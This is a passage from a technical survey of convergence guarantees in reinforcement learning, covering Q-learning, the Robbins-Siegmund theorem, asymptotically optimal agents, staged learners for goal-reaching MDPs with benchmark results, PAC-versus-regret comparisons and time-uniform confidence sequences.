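Step sizes and exploration can also interfere. Suppose all state-action pairs share the step size α = 1/t at step t, and the learner tries some action with probability 1/t. It tries that action infinitely often, but the step sizes it uses on those tries have an expected total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is less than 1.65, so the estimate may stay far from the true value. Basing the step size on a separate count of visits to each pair avoids this problem.

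Some algorithms can fail to converge even if they visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Monte Carlo Exploring Starts begins each episode from a chosen state-action pair, and estimates a pair's value by averaging the total rewards of all past episodes that passed through it. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis found an example in 1996 where it does not converge. Q-learning has an advantage here because the largest error in its expected targets is at most γ times the largest error in its current estimates, with γ < 1. Wang and colleagues prove almost-sure convergence for Monte Carlo Exploring Starts in MDPs where an optimal policy never returns to a state within an episode, as in blackjack. Dong and colleagues prove the same for a variant that explores by adding a bonus to rarely tried actions. They conjecture that this variant also fails to converge in some other MDPs.

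### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Many modern proofs of such results use a theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, state it for non-negative quantities zₙ, aₙ, xₙ and yₙ that the history up to step n determines. Suppose that

E[zₙ₊₁ | history up to step n] ≤ (1 + aₙ) · zₙ + xₙ − yₙ,

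and that Σaₙ and Σxₙ are finite with probability one. Then, with probability one, zₙ converges to a finite limit and Σyₙ is finite.

In applications zₙ is usually a squared distance from the target, xₙ is the noise that an update adds, and yₙ is the expected progress. For Q-learning with independent samples, the inequality takes the form

E[zₙ₊₁ | history up to step n] ≤ (1 − cαₙ) · zₙ + Kαₙ²,

with positive constants c and K. The noise terms Kαₙ² have a finite sum because Σα² is finite, so zₙ has a limit and Σαₙzₙ is finite. If the limit were positive, Σαₙzₙ would eventually grow at least as fast as a positive multiple of Σαₙ, which is infinite. The limit must therefore be zero.

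The summable term xₙ plays the same role as the summable failure probabilities in the first Borel-Cantelli lemma. Half of Lévy's lemma is a special case of the theorem. Let zₙ be the number of failures before step n and xₙ the probability of a failure at step n given the past, and set aₙ and yₙ to zero. By the theorem, if the conditional failure probabilities have a finite sum, the number of failures converges to a finite limit.

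*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses this approach to give the first computer-checked proof, in Lean, that Q-learning converges almost surely on data from a single continuing run. One motive was the serious errors found in published proofs in this area. Zhang cites a paper whose erratum withdraws a main result and a standard textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first.

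On a single run, each state depends on the one before, so the noise in an update doesn't average to zero given the past. The proof handles this by examining the estimates only at the ends of longer and longer blocks, so that later states depend little on the starting state. The theorem proves that the estimates converge for step sizes 1/(t+2)^ν with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the block argument, and other methods allow smaller values. The theorem also assumes that a fixed policy chooses the actions and keeps reaching every state-action pair, so it does not cover a learner that gradually shifts towards the actions it estimates to be best. Zhang expects that case to need major changes to the framework.

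Large problems have too many states for a table, so linear Q-learning computes its estimates as weighted sums of a few features. The inequality for this algorithm has Kαₙ in place of Kαₙ², and since Σαₙ is infinite, the noise isn't summable. Liu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. At step n, a quantity zₙ is multiplied by 1 − n^(−3/4), and then, with probability 1/n, a spike of size n^(1/4) is added. The average addition is n^(−3/4), as the inequality requires. But by the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, infinitely many spikes occur with probability one, and because their size grows without bound, zₙ is unbounded.

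Liu and colleagues exclude such spikes by also requiring that zₙ change by at most a constant times αₙ · (zₙ + 1) at each step. If Σα² is finite, zₙ then approaches the interval from 0 to K/c with probability one, where K/c is the point at which the noise and the correction balance. The result gives linear Q-learning its first almost-sure convergence rate, under suitable conditions on how it explores. However, the estimates converge only to a bounded region and may keep moving within it, so the result rules out runaway estimates but doesn't show that the resulting policy is good.

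### When the environment may be anything computable

Q-learning needs a finite set of states that it can visit again and again. An agent that talks with people may never see the same situation twice. For such cases some theorists take the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, and ask what a learner can achieve in every one of them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced two standards, and later work added a third. With Xₜ as the learner's error at step t, they require the following in every environment of the class:

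- strong asymptotic optimality: Xₜ → 0 with probability one;
- weak asymptotic optimality: (X₁ + … + Xₜ)/t → 0 with probability one;
- asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Xₜ] → 0.

The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. A learner with an error of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, satisfies the weak condition but not the one in mean. A learner can also satisfy the condition in mean but not the weak one. Suppose its run is divided into blocks that double in length, and the error throughout the kth block is 1 with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise, independently of the other blocks. The mean error tends to zero. But with probability one, infinitely many blocks have error 1, and at the end of each of these the average error so far is at least about one half.

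Simple exploration schedules no longer suffice here. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores with probability 1/t may miss something it can discover only at increasingly rare steps. If the chance to learn it comes only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The exploration probabilities must sum to infinity over the steps at which exploring would reveal something, and the agent doesn't know which steps those are.

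Planning optimally under a prior doesn't solve the problem either. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises its expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau proved that it isn't, because it eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter went further and showed that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, for any discount that a program can calculate. Their proof starts with an environment where the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. For a strongly asymptotically optimal policy, there must be a step T after which it never plays "down" enough times in a row to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that would take 29 steps.

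A second environment is identical until T. After that, the 29th consecutive "down" pays 1, and so does every later "down". The policy never plays such a stretch, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and makes the same choices. Its value in the second environment never exceeds 1/2, while a policy that always plays "down" has a value of at least 3/4.

A random policy can avoid this conclusion. Suppose that at each step t it independently forces itself to play down with probability t^(−1/29). That probability tends to zero, so the value lost by exploring does too. But the chance of 29 forced downs in a row is still about 1/t, and the sum of these chances over successive blocks of 29 steps is infinite, so with probability one the policy eventually finds the better reward, if there is one. The separate decisions matter because if the policy tossed one coin to decide whether to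 commit itself to all 29 steps, its value would drop by a fixed amount each time it committed, and this would happen infinitely often.

Four agents that do explore enough show how the method of exploration affects the guarantee:

| Agent | How it explores | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | follows the best policy for an environment drawn from its posterior | optimality in mean |
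| BayesExp | seeks information in longer and longer bursts | weak optimality |
| Inq | takes single steps of informative expeditions at random | strong optimality |
| AIQI | takes a random action at a constant rate | an error of at most ε in the limit, with probability one |

Cohen and colleagues class Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues prove convergence in mean, which doesn't imply weak optimality.

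BayesExp, which Leike credits to Lattimore, compares the information it could expect to gain with a threshold that falls to zero. If the expected gain is above the threshold, it explores by following the most informative policy for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry almost all of the discount weight. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. Its error may be large at the start of each exploration period, because it gives up reward for a whole horizon. These periods grow longer but also become rarer, and the average error tends to zero.

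Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), designed by Cohen and colleagues, avoids these drops by never committing to a whole expedition. It considers expeditions of every length m and takes each step of an m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). The caps keep the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1.

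The proof that Inq's exploration probability ρ tends to zero relies on the prior's finite entropy, which limits how much the agent can expect to learn about which environment is the true one. The agent completes all m steps of an expedition with probability ρ^m, and the expected information gain from a completed expedition is at least a constant times ρ. Each opportunity to explore therefore adds at least a constant times ρ^(m+1) to the agent's expected total information gain. Because that total is finite, the sum of ρ^(m+1) over all opportunities has a finite expectation, so ρ tends to zero with probability one. Once no expedition of a given length offers much information, the agent's predictions over that length are accurate for every course of action, and the policy it believes best is close to optimal.

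The bound on the sum is proportional to the entropy of the prior divided by the prior probability of the true environment. The sum is therefore finite in every environment, but no single bound holds for all of them, because the class contains environments with arbitrarily small prior probability.

In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid, averaged over 50 runs, an approximate version of Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible without a bounded horizon. Lattimore and Hutter had already found a discount, with weight 1/(k(k+1)) on step k, for which no deterministic policy achieves even weak optimality.

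*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces a more recent agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. AIQI never lowers its rate of random actions, so it always loses some reward to exploration, but one can choose that rate and the agent's other settings to bring the limiting error below any given ε. The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the true distribution of its rewards, which depends on how the agent behaves.

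No program can run Inq exactly in the full class. For any computable deterministic policy, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that calculates the policy's next action and gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the policy gets no reward while the optimal value is 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification of this construction also rules out strong optimality for computable random policies. A program can run Inq in smaller classes, such as any finite one. Even there, strong optimality compares the agent only with what is still attainable, so an agent that ruins its prospects on the first step satisfies it. Cohen and colleagues later proved that, under broad conditions, exploration thorough enough for asymptotic optimality leads to destruction or incapacity.

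## A complete proof: learning to reach a goal state

Exploration can't destroy an agent that practises in a simulator and can start again after every mistake. Palasamudram and colleagues prove convergence with probability one for such an agent learning to reach a goal state. Their proof is short enough to follow in full, and it combines a high-probability guarantee for each stage with the first Borel-Cantelli lemma.

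### The task

The learner knows the states, the actions and the starting state of a finite MDP, but not its transition probabilities. At each step it either takes an action in the simulator or resets it to the starting state. It also outputs a policy as its current best guess. A policy's value here is its probability of ever reaching a goal state.

Many richer tasks reduce to this one. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express instructions such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". The best chance of carrying out such an instruction equals the best chance of reaching certain states in an enlarged MDP.

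Ordinary discounted Q-learning with a reward of 1 at the goal can favour a policy that is less likely to reach it. Suppose one action waits for an opening that has probability 1/1000 at each step, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Another action reaches the goal at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails for good. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the first action has a value of about 0.09 and the second about 0.5. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward scheme chosen without knowledge of the transition probabilities avoids this problem in every MDP.

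Rare transitions also rule out PAC learning for this task, unless the learner is given something like p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues' learner isn't given p_min, so it starts with a guess and keeps lowering it.

### What the learner does in stage k

In stage k the learner sets p_k = δ_k = ε_k = 2^(−k). Here p_k is its guess for p_min, while δ_k and ε_k are the stage's failure probability and tolerance, as before. It then goes through four steps:

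1. It simulates N_k episodes. At each step of an episode it picks a random action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise an action that looked best at the end of the previous stage.
2. It builds a partial model from its counts. For each transition it takes the observed frequency and subtracts a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, so that the estimate is probably no higher than the true probability.
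3. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state. The subtracted margins leave some probability unassigned. The lower bound treats this remainder as certain failure and the upper bound treats it as certain success.
4. It outputs a policy that takes an action with the highest upper bound in each state.

Loops can keep the upper bounds from converging to the true values. Suppose the starting state leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a pair of states that lead only to each other. The upper bounds of these two states start at 1, and each update copies one from the other, so both stay at 1. The starting state's upper bound then also stays at 1, although its true value is 1/2. To fix this, the learner merges any set of states in which it could stay forever, known as an end component, into a single state. It assigns staying there a value of 0 unless the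 set contains a goal. In the example, the starting state's upper bound then falls to 1/2.

Before the learner merges a loop, the chance that it has missed an exit must be small. If every exit has probability at least p_k, the chance of missing a given exit in n tries of the relevant action is at most (1 − p_k)^n. At stage 10, where p_k is 1/1024, about 7,100 tries reduce this chance to one in a thousand. But if the guess p_k is still above p_min, the learner may wrongly conclude that the goal can't be reached from a loop that has a rare exit to it.

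### From stage guarantees to probability one

The guarantee holds once the guess falls below p_min, which happens at stage 6 if p_min is 0.03. From then on, with enough simulations, the output policy is within ε_k of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. A stage can fail because a transition estimate is wrong, or because the learner misjudges a loop or sees some transition too rarely. The proof assigns each of these three failures a share of δ_k, so by the union bound the probability that any of them occurs is at most δ_k.

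To make the estimates accurate enough, the learner has to see each transition at least

s_k = 32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε_k² · p_k^(2r))

times. Here δ_P is the part of δ_k that the proof allots to errors in one transition estimate, and r is a number of steps within which the best policy achieves all but ε_k/4 of its value. The rarest transition may lie up to |S| moves from the start, where |S| is the number of states. Each move requires the learner to pick the right action at random and then a transition of probability at least p_k, so one episode includes the rarest transition with probability at least

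(μ · p_k / |A|)^|S|,

where |A| is the number of actions.

With five states, two actions, μ = 0.1 and r = 5, these formulas ask for about 2 × 10^40 sightings of each transition at stage 10, and allow for one sighting in every 3.6 × 10^21 episodes. The total is nearly 10^62 episodes. The proof only needs N_k to be finite. (It also takes a suitable r for granted, although r depends on the unknown MDP. The learner could use 2^k · |S|, which eventually exceeds the r that any given MDP requires. That makes N_k far larger, but still finite.)

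The second step turns "nearly optimal" into "optimal". The learner only outputs memoryless deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates the standard result that some policy of this kind is optimal among all policies. There are finitely many such policies, at most 32 with five states and two actions. So if any fall short of the optimum, the smallest shortfall, ε_diff, is positive. Once ε_k is below ε_diff, such a policy within ε_k of optimal is exactly optimal.

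Let K_opt be the first stage at which the guess is low enough and ε_k is below ε_diff. The policy at each stage k ≥ K_opt is optimal with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

A stage fails if its policy is not optimal. Each stage before K_opt fails with probability at most 1, and each later stage k fails with probability at most 2^(−k). These probabilities sum to at most K_opt, which is finite. By the first Borel-Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many stages fail, so every policy after some stage is exactly optimal.

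Palasamudram and colleagues' proof allows failures from stage K_opt onward, with total probability at most 2^(1−K_opt), or about 3% if K_opt is 6. This is slightly weaker than their description of K_opt as the stage beyond which only optimal policies appear, because K_opt is a fixed number for each MDP, whereas the stage of the last failure is random and can come later.

For a learner like theirs, exact optimality is equivalent to ordinary convergence of the value, though they present it as stronger. The learner's policies can have only finitely many values, so if those values converge to the optimum, they eventually equal it.

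### How late K_opt can be

Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on ε_diff by further assuming that all transition probabilities are rational and that every policy eventually reaches a final state. The transition probabilities for each state and action have a lowest common denominator, and D is the largest of these denominators.

Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted average of the values of its successors, so the values solve a system of linear equations. Multiplying by the denominators turns all the coefficients into whole numbers. Cramer's rule then writes each value as a fraction with a denominator of at most (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|. Two different fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′). So if two policies have different values, the difference is at least

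(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For five states, two actions and D = 10, this equals 20^(−20) · 2^(−10), or about 10^(−29). Stage 97 is the first at which 2^(−k) falls below this value.

In the same example, the guess for p_min is low enough by stage 4, because a non-zero fraction with a denominator of at most 10 is at least 1/10. But the learner cannot detect this, so it halves the guess another 93 times before stage 97, and the number of simulations the proof requires rises with each halving.

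Knowing p_min would not close the gap either. An action that leads to two states with probabilities 0.499 and 0.501 has no rare transitions, yet it gives D = 1,000. With five states and two actions, the guaranteed stage then moves to 230.

These stage numbers all come from a worst-case bound, and the true gap may be much wider. For example, if every policy's value were a multiple of 0.1, an ε_k of 1/16 would be small enough, and the learner reaches that at stage 4.

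### Nine benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues tested a Python implementation on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials on each and a limit of 36 hours. They call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large". Their program instead uses a number of simulations that grows only with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

| Benchmark | Optimal value | Value of learned policy | Stage at which it settled | Samples by then |
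|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Zeroconf | 0.00002 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Dining Philosophers | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Consensus | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Rabin | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| IJ 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Firewire | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
| CSMA | 0.5 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman | 0.551 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |

The policies settled at a median of stage 2. On Dining Philosophers, the policy also settled at stage 2, but the upper and lower value bounds began to converge only around stage 16. This gap is plausible because the learner can pick the right action once it ranks the actions correctly, while tight bounds require accurate probability estimates. It means that for many stages the learner lacked the evidence to show that its policy was good.

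The early policies are less impressive than the median suggests. Six of the nine benchmarks have an optimal value of 1. Chang and Bansal (2026) report in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that these six have no end components outside their final states. They explain their learner's quick success on these benchmarks with a theorem about MDPs in which every reachable final state is a goal. In an MDP with both properties, every policy reaches the goal with probability one, so any policy a learner outputs is optimal.

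Zeroconf is hardly a test of the policy either, because a policy that never reaches the goal has the same value as the best one to two decimal places. Palasamudram and colleagues list the optimal value as 0, but Chang and Bansal give it as 0.00002.

In the remaining two cases, CSMA and Pacman, the learned policies came within about 0.01 of the optimum. Pacman has 498 states and 552 state-action pairs. Even if D is only 2, its guaranteed stage under the gap formula is above 3,200, but the policy settled at stage 7.

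Chang and Bansal also reran the program on all nine benchmarks, again for up to 36 hours. They took the midpoint between its two bounds as its estimate of the optimal value. The estimate came within 0.01 of the true value and stayed there on only two benchmarks, IJ 3 (after 28 million samples) and Rabin (after 930 million). This doesn't conflict with the earlier results, because here they were measuring the learner's value estimates, not its policies.

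Their own learner, Quasar, needs no guess for p_min. It is Q-learning without a discount, for MDPs that have no end components outside their final states. (Three of the benchmarks do have such components, so Chang and Bansal merge them before learning starts.) A discount normally makes the errors shrink with each update, and Chang and Bansal show that the length of an episode can have the same effect. Let T be the longest expected time to a final state from any state under any policy. With suitable weights on the errors, an exact update multiplies the largest weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T. For T = 1,000 this bound is 0.999, which is still enough for the estimates to converge with probability one. The policies that are best according to these estimates then become exactly optimal after finitely many steps, as in the staged algorithm.

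A version of Quasar that updates each episode from its last step back to its first came within 0.01 of the optimal value on all nine benchmarks. On Zeroconf, however, the optimal value is only 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already within 0.01. After learning, the error was still 0.00002.

### Output policies and behaviour

Both convergence theorems are about the policies that the learner outputs, and they do not guarantee that the learner's own episodes go well. For example, a corridor might have ten junctions, each with one action that leads on towards the goal and another that leads to a dead end. The optimal policy has value 1, and the learner will almost surely output it at every stage from some point on. But if μ is 0.1, the learner takes the wrong turn with probability 0.05 at each junction. It gets through all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of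 its episodes fail, however many stages it has completed.

Quasar also explores at a constant rate. Chang and Bansal stress that the value of its behaviour stays away from the optimum, and that the convergence guarantee would be false if applied to that behaviour. In a simulator, failed episodes use only computing time. To make the behaviour improve as well, one could lower μ at each stage. With μ = 1/k, for example, failures in the corridor would become rarer and rarer, but each stage would need more simulations.

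Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, judge a learner by the policies it executes. They call a learner regret-free if its regret after K episodes, divided by K, tends to zero. Their algorithm takes p_min and δ as inputs. Before each episode, it finds the transition probabilities consistent with its data, assumes the most favourable of these, and follows the best policy for them until it reaches the goal or a deadline passes. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its regret grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

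Palasamudram and colleagues consider regret-free guarantees much weaker than their own, because a regret-free learner can use suboptimal policies infinitely often even when δ is zero. An example is the learner that pulls the worse arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The comparison reverses if we judge the learner by its behaviour, so neither guarantee implies the other. The learner in the corridor with μ = 0.1 loses about 0.4 per episode forever, so its regret grows in proportion to K even though its output policies are eventually all optimal.

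Another advantage of the regret bound is that it applies to a stated number of episodes, but it may be informative only when that number is very large. With five states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Majumdar and colleagues' formula improves on the trivial bound of K only after about 2 × 10^14 episodes.

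## The case for a fixed confidence level

Someone who deploys a learner has to decide how much data to collect and when to start relying on the result. A bound with a stated ε, δ and number of samples helps with both decisions, whereas a guarantee with probability one doesn't help with either unless it comes with a rate.

Suppose the learner that commits to one of two arms has a million pulls, and the arms' means differ by 0.1. If it pulls each arm 600 times before committing, it loses 60 units of expected reward while exploring. It then has up to a 5% chance of choosing the wrong arm, which adds at most about 5,000 units to the expected loss. If it pulls each arm 2,764 times, it loses 276 units while exploring, but the chance of a wrong choice falls to at most one in a million and adds at most 0.1. Anyone who knows the gap can work out before the first pull that the longer exploration is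 better.

The number of pulls grows slowly as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks, because it is proportional to ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million makes it 50,000 times smaller, but ln(1/δ) only rises from 3.0 to 13.8, so the learner needs 4.6 times as many pulls. For comparison, halving the gap it has to detect would require four times as many.

### PAC and regret in MDPs

Most theorems of this kind are about MDPs with S states and A actions, where the learner acts in episodes of H steps. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so an episode is worth at most H. The learner chooses a policy for each episode on the basis of its data so far, and Xₖ is the error of the policy in episode k. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare guarantees by means of two totals:

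- N_ε, the number of episodes in an infinite run with Xₖ > ε;
- R(T) = X₁ + … + X_T, the regret after T episodes.

Both totals vary from run to run. A learner is (ε, δ)-PAC if

P(N_ε > F) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). It has a high-probability regret bound if, for each T, R(T) exceeds a stated function of T with probability at most δ. In the uniform version, a single event of probability at least 1 − δ covers every T. An expected regret bound limits the mean of R(T) over all runs, including those that go wrong.

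*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results since 2018, uses a different definition of PAC, in which, after N episodes, the learner outputs a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner then plays that policy forever, it makes at most N errors above ε. Getting such a policy from a limit on the number of bad episodes takes an extra step, because we don't know which episodes are bad. But if at most N are bad, a policy drawn at random from the first 20N episodes is bad with probability at most 5%.

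According to Steier, the best possible worst-case bounds are now known up to logarithmic factors. They are SAH³/ε² episodes for PAC learning and √(SAH³K) for the regret after K episodes. With 5 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 1.5 million episodes, and the second gives a regret of 150,000 after that many episodes, or an average of 0.1 per episode. The logarithmic dependence on δ is also unavoidable, since Dann and colleagues note that one can prove a lower bound proportional to log(SA/δ).

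Such formulas let researchers compare methods before running them. For an MDP with a million states, two actions and 10 steps, the formula for a table of states gives 2 × 10⁹/ε² episodes. If 20 known features describe the rewards and transitions linearly, the formula d³H⁴/ε², where d is the number of features, gives 8 × 10⁷/ε², or 25 times fewer. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

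When the best action in each state is clearly better than the others, the regret can be much smaller than the worst case. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) gives a learner whose regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, stays below C · log(1/δ) for all T at once, where C depends on the gaps between actions. If the run length T is known, setting δ = 1/T gives an expected regret of at most C · log T.

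### What these bounds allow

A PAC bound for ε = 0.1 does not limit how often a learner makes errors of 0.05. A learner could spend a million pulls on an arm that is 0.05 worse than the best one, lose 50,000 units, and still have N_ε = 0. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms can behave this way because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of optimal.

Choosing a smaller ε for a longer run helps only partly. Suppose a learner makes C/ε² errors that cost up to H each and loses ε in every other episode. Its regret is then about

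CH/ε² + εT.

For a fixed ε, this grows in proportion to T. Setting ε proportional to T^(−1/3) balances the two terms and gives a regret of order T^(2/3). With all constants set to 1, the regret after a million episodes is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner whose regret grows like √T. Choosing ε this way also requires knowing T in advance.

Regret bounds have the opposite weakness, because they don't distinguish a few severe errors from many slight ones. Dann and colleagues show that for any regret bound that tends to infinity, however slowly, some learner satisfies it but makes infinitely many errors of a fixed size. For example, a learner might pull the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

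This also happens with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which the bonus for an arm with n pulls at time t is √(ln(2t²/δ)/n). While an arm is not being pulled, n stays the same and t grows, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough that UCB pulls the arm again. With two arms whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, observed averages close to those means and δ = 5%, UCB has pulled the worse arm about 2,800 times by step one million and about 5,900 times by step one trillion.

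### Two bandits that are hard to tell apart

One might hope to find a learner with a finite PAC bound for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than T. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves both in all two-armed bandits. (As the proof shows, this is true only of deterministic learners.)

Two bandits each have an arm A that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in the first bandit and 0.7 in the second. Suppose that, in the first bandit, a learner pulls B at most N times with probability at least 95%.

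A pull of B that pays is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely in the second bandit as in the first, and a pull of B that pays nothing is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. Pulls of A have the same probabilities in both. So any history with at most N pulls of B is at least 0.6^N times as likely in the second bandit as in the first. In the second bandit, then, the learner pulls B at most N times with probability at least 0.95 × 0.6^N. But B is now the better arm, and every other pull loses 0.1. The expected regret after T pulls is at least

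0.95 × 0.6^N × 0.1 × (T − N),

which grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, a learner has to pull both arms infinitely often with probability one.

The proportion may be very small. For N = 600, the factor 0.6^N is about 10^(−133), although this is a crude lower bound. If the learner commits after 600 pulls of each arm, its chance of a wrong choice in the second bandit is about one in 7,600 by a normal approximation. The expected loss from wrong choices exceeds the 60 units lost during exploration only after about 4.6 million pulls. In shorter runs, the conflict between the two guarantees hardly matters in this example.

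Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, noticed that the theorem covers only learners that never randomise, because its proof infers few pulls of B from few errors above ε. A learner that explores with probability 1/t, for example, never stops pulling B, even though the error of its policy tends to zero. Sukenik and Merlis prove that a version of Thompson sampling has both a finite PAC bound for every ε and an expected regret of order at most √T.

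### Bounds that hold at every time

A learner that stops at a given ε needs valid confidence bounds for only a finite amount of data, while one that improves indefinitely needs bounds that stay valid as the data accumulate.

A bound for one fixed sample size doesn't have this property. Suppose rewards are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The law of the iterated logarithm states that, with probability one, the largest deviations of their average from μ keep returning to about σ√(2 ln ln n / n) as n grows. Since ln ln n grows without limit, the average will miss μ by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often. An interval with 95% coverage at each n separately will therefore be wrong infinitely often.

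The main tool for bounds that hold at all times is Ville's inequality, which *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes as a counterpart of Markov's inequality for whole sequences. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games. Markov's inequality limits the chance that the gambler has at least 20 units at a given time to 5%. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever having 20 units to the same 5%. If Wₜ is the gambler's capital at time t,

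P(Wₜ ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops betting when their capital first reaches 1/δ. Their expected capital at any time t is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that they have reached 1/δ by time t is at most δ. This bound holds for every t, so it also holds for the whole run.

For rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, a suitable "capital" is

Wₜ = exp(λ · (sum of the first t rewards − tμ) − λ²t/8),

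where λ is any positive number. Given the past, each new reward multiplies W by a factor whose expected value is at most 1. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward exceeds μ by less than

ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/8

at every t. With δ = 5%, the λ that makes this smallest at t = 1,000 gives a width of 0.039 there. Hoeffding's one-sided bound for that sample size alone has exactly the same width. But the new bound never falls below λ/8, which is 0.019 in this case, however much data arrives.

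Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, remove this floor by changing λ during the run. They divide the run into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, and give each epoch its own λ and share of δ. The epoch number k at time t is about log₂ t, so a share proportional to 1/k^1.4 adds only about 1.4 ln ln t to the logarithm in the bound. Ville's inequality covers every time within an epoch, and a union bound over the epochs extends the guarantee to the whole run.

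The result is a confidence sequence, a sequence of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula of Howard and colleagues gives a half-width of

0.85 · √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/t).

The table compares it with Hoeffding's bound for a single sample size and with a union bound that splits the same 5% across all sample sizes in proportion to 1/t².

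| Rewards observed | Valid at this sample size only | Valid always, by a 1/t² union bound | Valid always, by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0022 |
| 10¹² | 0.0000014 | 0.0000055 | 0.0000023 |

Requiring validity at all times makes the bound about 1.5 times as wide at a thousand rewards and 1.7 times as wide at a trillion. The law of the iterated logarithm prevents any confidence sequence from shrinking faster than √(ln ln t / t). *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that a bound that is tighter late in the run has to be looser early on, because the same total δ has to cover both. At realistic sample sizes, a bound with a slightly worse rate may be the better choice.

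### Uniform-PAC and UBEV

With bounds of this kind, Dann and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee, which they call Uniform-PAC:

P(N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ.

Unlike an ordinary PAC guarantee, which covers one ε, this guarantee covers every ε on a single event of probability at least 1 − δ. On that event, each N_ε is finite, so errors above any given ε eventually stop and Xₖ tends to zero.

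The same event also gives a regret bound. Suppose, leaving out logarithms, that N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε. Among the first T episodes, at most min(T, C/ε²) have an error above ε. The regret is the integral of the number of such episodes over all levels ε, so

R(T) ≤ ∫₀^H min(T, C/ε²) dε ≤ 2√(CT).

This removes the T^(2/3) loss that comes from tuning a PAC learner to one ε.

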